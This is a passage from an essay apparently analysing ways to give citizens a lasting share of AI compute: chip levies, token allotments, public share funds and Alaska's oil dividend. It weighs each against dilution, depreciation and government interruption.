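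Such a levy works well against dilution. Suppose citizens start with a share s₀ of the world's compute and receive a fraction f of everything added afterwards. If the stock grows by a factor G each year and nobody scraps anything, their share after T years is

s(T) = f + (s₀ − f) / G^T

The share approaches f, and does so faster when the stock grows faster, because new chips soon make up most of the total. The table uses growth of 2.5 times a year and shows percentages of the world's compute.

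| Years later | One-time gift of a tenth | Levy of a tenth, starting from nothing | The same levy, stopped after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 9.7 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 9.9 | 1.5 |

After three years, people who start with nothing and receive chips through the levy hold nearly fifteen times as much compute as people who received a single grant of a tenth of the world's chips. But rapid growth in the world's compute also makes the levy easy to defeat. If a government stops it, the citizens' share falls by 60 per cent within a year, even though they keep every chip they already have. A government could also defeat the levy without repealing the law, by delaying deliveries for two years.

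Buyers and makers would share the cost. To earn the same revenue, a maker who gives up one chip in ten has to charge 11 per cent more for each of the others. In a shortage, when prices are already as high as buyers will pay, more of the cost would fall on the maker. The citizens would still have to house and power the chips. On the growth figures given earlier, a tenth of the compute added in 2026 is about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, which would need up to two gigawatts even if it were all Nvidia's efficient B300s.

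The US government has said it will take a cut of Nvidia's revenue from chips sold in China, as Scott Stanford notes in an opinion piece for The Information. That money goes to the government, though, and a country can only impose a levy on chips made, sold or installed there. If the levy is heavy enough, companies will build their data centres elsewhere.

### A yearly allotment of compute

A yearly allotment of AI capacity leaves the provider responsible for the chips and for replacing them. Sam Altman described a version of this on comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025, as a variation on his earlier idea of universal basic compute. Part of the world's AI capacity, measured in tokens, would be divided equally among everyone on Earth, according to Harvey (2025, *Sam Altman’s Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*). People could use, sell or pool their tokens. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman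 explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes him as saying "Everybody gets one trillion tokens".

He was evidently improvising. Eight H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model produced about 10,400 tokens a second in Cao and colleagues' comparison. At that speed, all the compute sold by the end of 2025, running nonstop, would produce about 100 million tokens a year for each person, and a trillion is 10,000 times that. Smaller models would narrow the gap but not come close to eliminating it. A hundred million tokens cost about $88 at the price quoted earlier for a similar model, so an equal share of the world's entire capacity would not yet be worth much to someone in a rich country.

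The number of tokens promised matters less than the rule for changing it, because an allocation keeps its share of a growing total only if it is set as a percentage of capacity. Tokens are a poor unit either way, since a small model uses far less compute per token than a leading one. A provider that could choose the model could deliver every promised token and still keep most of the capacity.

The owners of the data centres pay for new hardware, unless taxpayers reimburse them. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, objects that people who receive compute from a company are its customers, whereas they could vote to change a tax-funded payment. Weeks adds that nobody can pay the rent with compute. The right to sell tokens partly answers that objection, though poorer people would then tend to sell their tokens, just as they would tend to sell chips.

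An allotment is also almost useless for a strike. If citizens own chips and refuse to run them, the ruler has fewer chips to use. But if they have an allotment and refuse to use their tokens, the provider can sell the spare capacity to the ruler. To withhold compute, they would need a right to leave their share of the machines idle, and the provider would have to respect it.

The provider could also end the allotment within hours. A government could order it to exclude some recipients, as the United States did in November 2026 when it banned Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips abroad. A global allotment would depend on a few countries continuing to serve everyone else.

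### A fund that holds shares

A public fund that owns shares in AI companies doesn't need to buy hardware, because each company can replace its own chips using its revenue and the money it raises. OpenAI proposed such a fund in a policy paper published on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the plan, under which the fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Governments and companies would work out where its initial money comes from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas early and exploratory, and Tech Policy Press criticises the fund's mechanisms as vague.

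Altman later suggested giving 5 per cent of OpenAI to such a fund and wanted other leading AI companies to do the same, according to a Financial Times report cited in the blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, which calls the offer too small. The stake would be a small claim on compute. OpenAI was using about 8.5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch's estimates, and 5 per cent of that is about 0.4 per cent of the world's compute. OpenAI also rents much of its compute, so a shareholder would often have an indirect interest in a lease rather than in the chips.

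Bernie Sanders's bill would go much further, using a one-time tax to put half the stock of large AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million of annual AI sales, and that those with other businesses would have to separate them from the AI business. The bill also authorises yearly spending of 5 per cent of the fund's average market value, enough at first for about $1,000 per person. The fund may not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends.

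Money paid out in those dividends couldn't be spent on replacing hardware. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion. Since the fund would own half of each company and other shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. That is nearly as much as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest in 2026. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit yet. If they paid no dividends, the fund would have no income to distribute.

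The fund's stake would also shrink whenever the companies sold new shares to pay for chips. If they increased the number of shares by a tenth every year, a 50 per cent stake would fall to 31 per cent in five years. The stake's value might still rise, because the new money buys assets, but the fund would gradually lose the votes that, in Sanders's view, let the public block harmful decisions.

Those votes are a risk as well as a safeguard. A seven-member commission would cast them. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. A president with a friendly Congress could in time fill the commission with allies, who would control up to half the votes in every large American AI company, the kind of concentration that distributed ownership was supposed to prevent.

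Stanford objects in The Information that all these plans leave the shares with the government and never explain how a citizen would earn a stake, hold it or receive money from it. He is too harsh on Sanders, whose bill does provide for direct payments. But individual accounts would partly address the worry about the commission, because a president could not appoint the 267 million shareholders. Roll Call reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned universal capital accounts as one option.

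Giving shares to individuals brings back the problem that owners may sell them. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and within months many people sold theirs cheaply to buyers who went on to control those companies. A rule against selling would prevent that. But people who own a tiny fraction of a company also seldom vote, and whoever votes on their behalf becomes powerful.

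### Alaska's dividend

Shares and allotments spare citizens from depreciation because a company owns the chips and replaces them, but this also leaves citizens with no hardware of their own if the payments stop. In a dispute with the government, a household could keep using an old A100 it owned but would lose an allotment the same day. Alaska's experience shows how easily a payment can stop, even in a democracy with working courts.

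In 1976, Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The amendment lets the state invest the fund's principal but not spend it. Since 1982, almost every resident has received a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. A statute, not the constitution, sets the dividend formula.

Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and left Alaska with a large deficit. In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, in line with the formula, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half. Each resident received $1,022 instead of a little over $2,000. State Senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued.

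The Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the state in August 2017, in *Wielechowski v. State*. Alaska's constitution forbids laws that commit state revenue to a particular purpose in advance. The court held that the 1976 amendment exempts the royalties that go into the fund but not the income that comes out. The dividend formula therefore doesn't authorize payment by itself. The legislature has to appropriate the money each year, and the governor can veto the appropriation.

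Legislators have since treated the dividend as another budget item. It was $992 in 2020, $3,284 in 2022 including an energy payment, and $1,000 in 2025. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 on a promise to pay the full formula amount, but the legislature did not pay it in any year up to 2025. Angry voters could therefore replace the governor and still not get the full dividend.

The Alaska fund itself remained intact. The state's constitution protects the fund's principal but lets politicians decide how to use its yearly earnings. Sanders's bill would similarly bar its fund from selling its shares but require an appropriation for payments. Weeks describes Norway's much larger fund as a public claim that no court or company can take away, but notes that parliament sets the payouts each year.

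Compute is more vulnerable than cash to this kind of interruption. An Alaskan who received half a dividend in 2016 was about $1,000 poorer, and the loss did not grow. But if citizens hold a tenth of the world's compute through a levy, the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year, and a government halves one year's delivery, their share falls to 7 per cent. If the government cancels the delivery, their share falls to 4 per cent, and a year after deliveries resume it has recovered only to 7.6 per cent. Walker was trying to balance a budget, but a ruler who wanted to weaken the citizens could choose the year in which to cut deliveries.

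### Safeguards

A constitution can protect the payments from a public fund as well as the fund itself. Fortune (2026) notes that Texas and New Mexico have run public funds for decades, mainly to pay for education. New Mexico's constitution sets the annual payout from its largest fund at a fixed percentage of the fund's average value over five years, so no governor can veto it. The legislature can still cut the schools' other funding by the same amount. Such a rule would have protected Alaskans in 2016. It works when the government obeys its courts, so it gives people most of the protection they need in ordinary times but little against a coup.

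Independent trustees could own the chips and decide on purchases without asking the government. They would need their own funding and staggered terms, and no single office should be able to appoint or dismiss most of them. Citizens could elect some trustees, and unions, universities or local governments could choose others. A single national trust would give a small group control of a great deal of compute, so a hundred separate trusts would be safer, though each would get worse terms from lenders and chip makers.

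A distributor could also pay for the replacements in advance. If calculations per dollar keep improving by 30 per cent a year and the money earns 5 per cent, replacing a chip's capacity every six years costs less each time. Measured in today's money, each replacement costs this fraction of the one before:

1 / (1.3 × 1.05)⁶ = 0.155

Adding up all future replacements gives 0.155 / (1 − 0.155), or 18 per cent of the original price. For hardware that costs $27,000, an endowment of about $4,900 would renew the capacity indefinitely. The endowment needed depends heavily on how fast chips improve. It rises to 48 per cent of the price if they improve by 15 per cent a year, and to almost three times the price if they stop improving. The endowment doesn't cover electricity, and it works best for a group, which can buy whole chips.

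To prepay for holding a tenth of the world's compute for just three years at 2.5-fold growth, an endowment would have to be nearly seven times the price of the original chips, not counting rent. Any such endowment would also tempt a government short of money. Trustees could keep it abroad, but then a foreign government could freeze it.

Staggered purchases limit the damage from an interruption. Suppose a village spends the same amount on chips every year and keeps each batch for six years. Since chips improve, the newest batch supplies 29 per cent of its capacity and the oldest only 8 per cent. If a ruler blocks one year's purchase, the village loses 8 per cent of its capacity when the oldest batch is retired. After three blocked years, it has lost 31 per cent. A village that bought all its chips at once could lose all its capacity if the purchase were blocked at the end of the six years,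 though it would lose nothing from a block early on. Buying every year also averages out prices, which would have helped anyone who needed chips in 2026.

Staggering protects the village's capacity, which is enough for a newspaper, but not its share of the world's compute.

Montana passed a right-to-compute law in 2025. The law requires state restrictions on privately owning or using computing equipment for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A Montanan whose town tried to confiscate an A100 would have a strong case. But the law doesn't bind the federal government, and a later legislature can repeal it. It also doesn't fund replacement hardware, so the chip it protects falls further behind every year. It protects data centre owners just as much as families, so a company might cite it against a levy on its chips.

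All of these designs also need chip makers willing to sell. Nvidia has 85 per cent of the data-centre GPU market, according to Liberman and Liberman, and Adebayo reports that two customers accounted for 39 per cent of its revenue in one quarter.

The table compares the designs without these added safeguards.

| Design | Who pays for renewal | What it can maintain | Who holds the machines | How someone could stop it |
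|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory saving | The owner, from rent | Capacity, if the chip is busy enough | The owner or a hired operator | A government seizes the savings or lets owners spend them; the chips remain |
| Cooperative | Members, from rent | Capacity | The cooperative | Members vote to sell up, or a government seizes the site |
| Gonka | Each host | Whatever each host can afford | Each host | A government bans it, but must find the machines one by one |
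| SPAN's home units | SPAN | Whatever SPAN chooses | SPAN owns and controls them; households provide space | SPAN cuts off the units remotely |
| Levy on new chips | Chip makers and buyers | Share | Citizens or trustees | A government stops deliveries; 60 per cent of the share goes within a year at recent growth |
| Yearly allotment | The provider or taxpayers | Share, if set as a percentage of compute | The provider | The provider or its government ends it the same day |
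| Public fund | The companies and their investors | The companies' own hardware | The companies | A veto stops the payments; taking the shares needs a new law |
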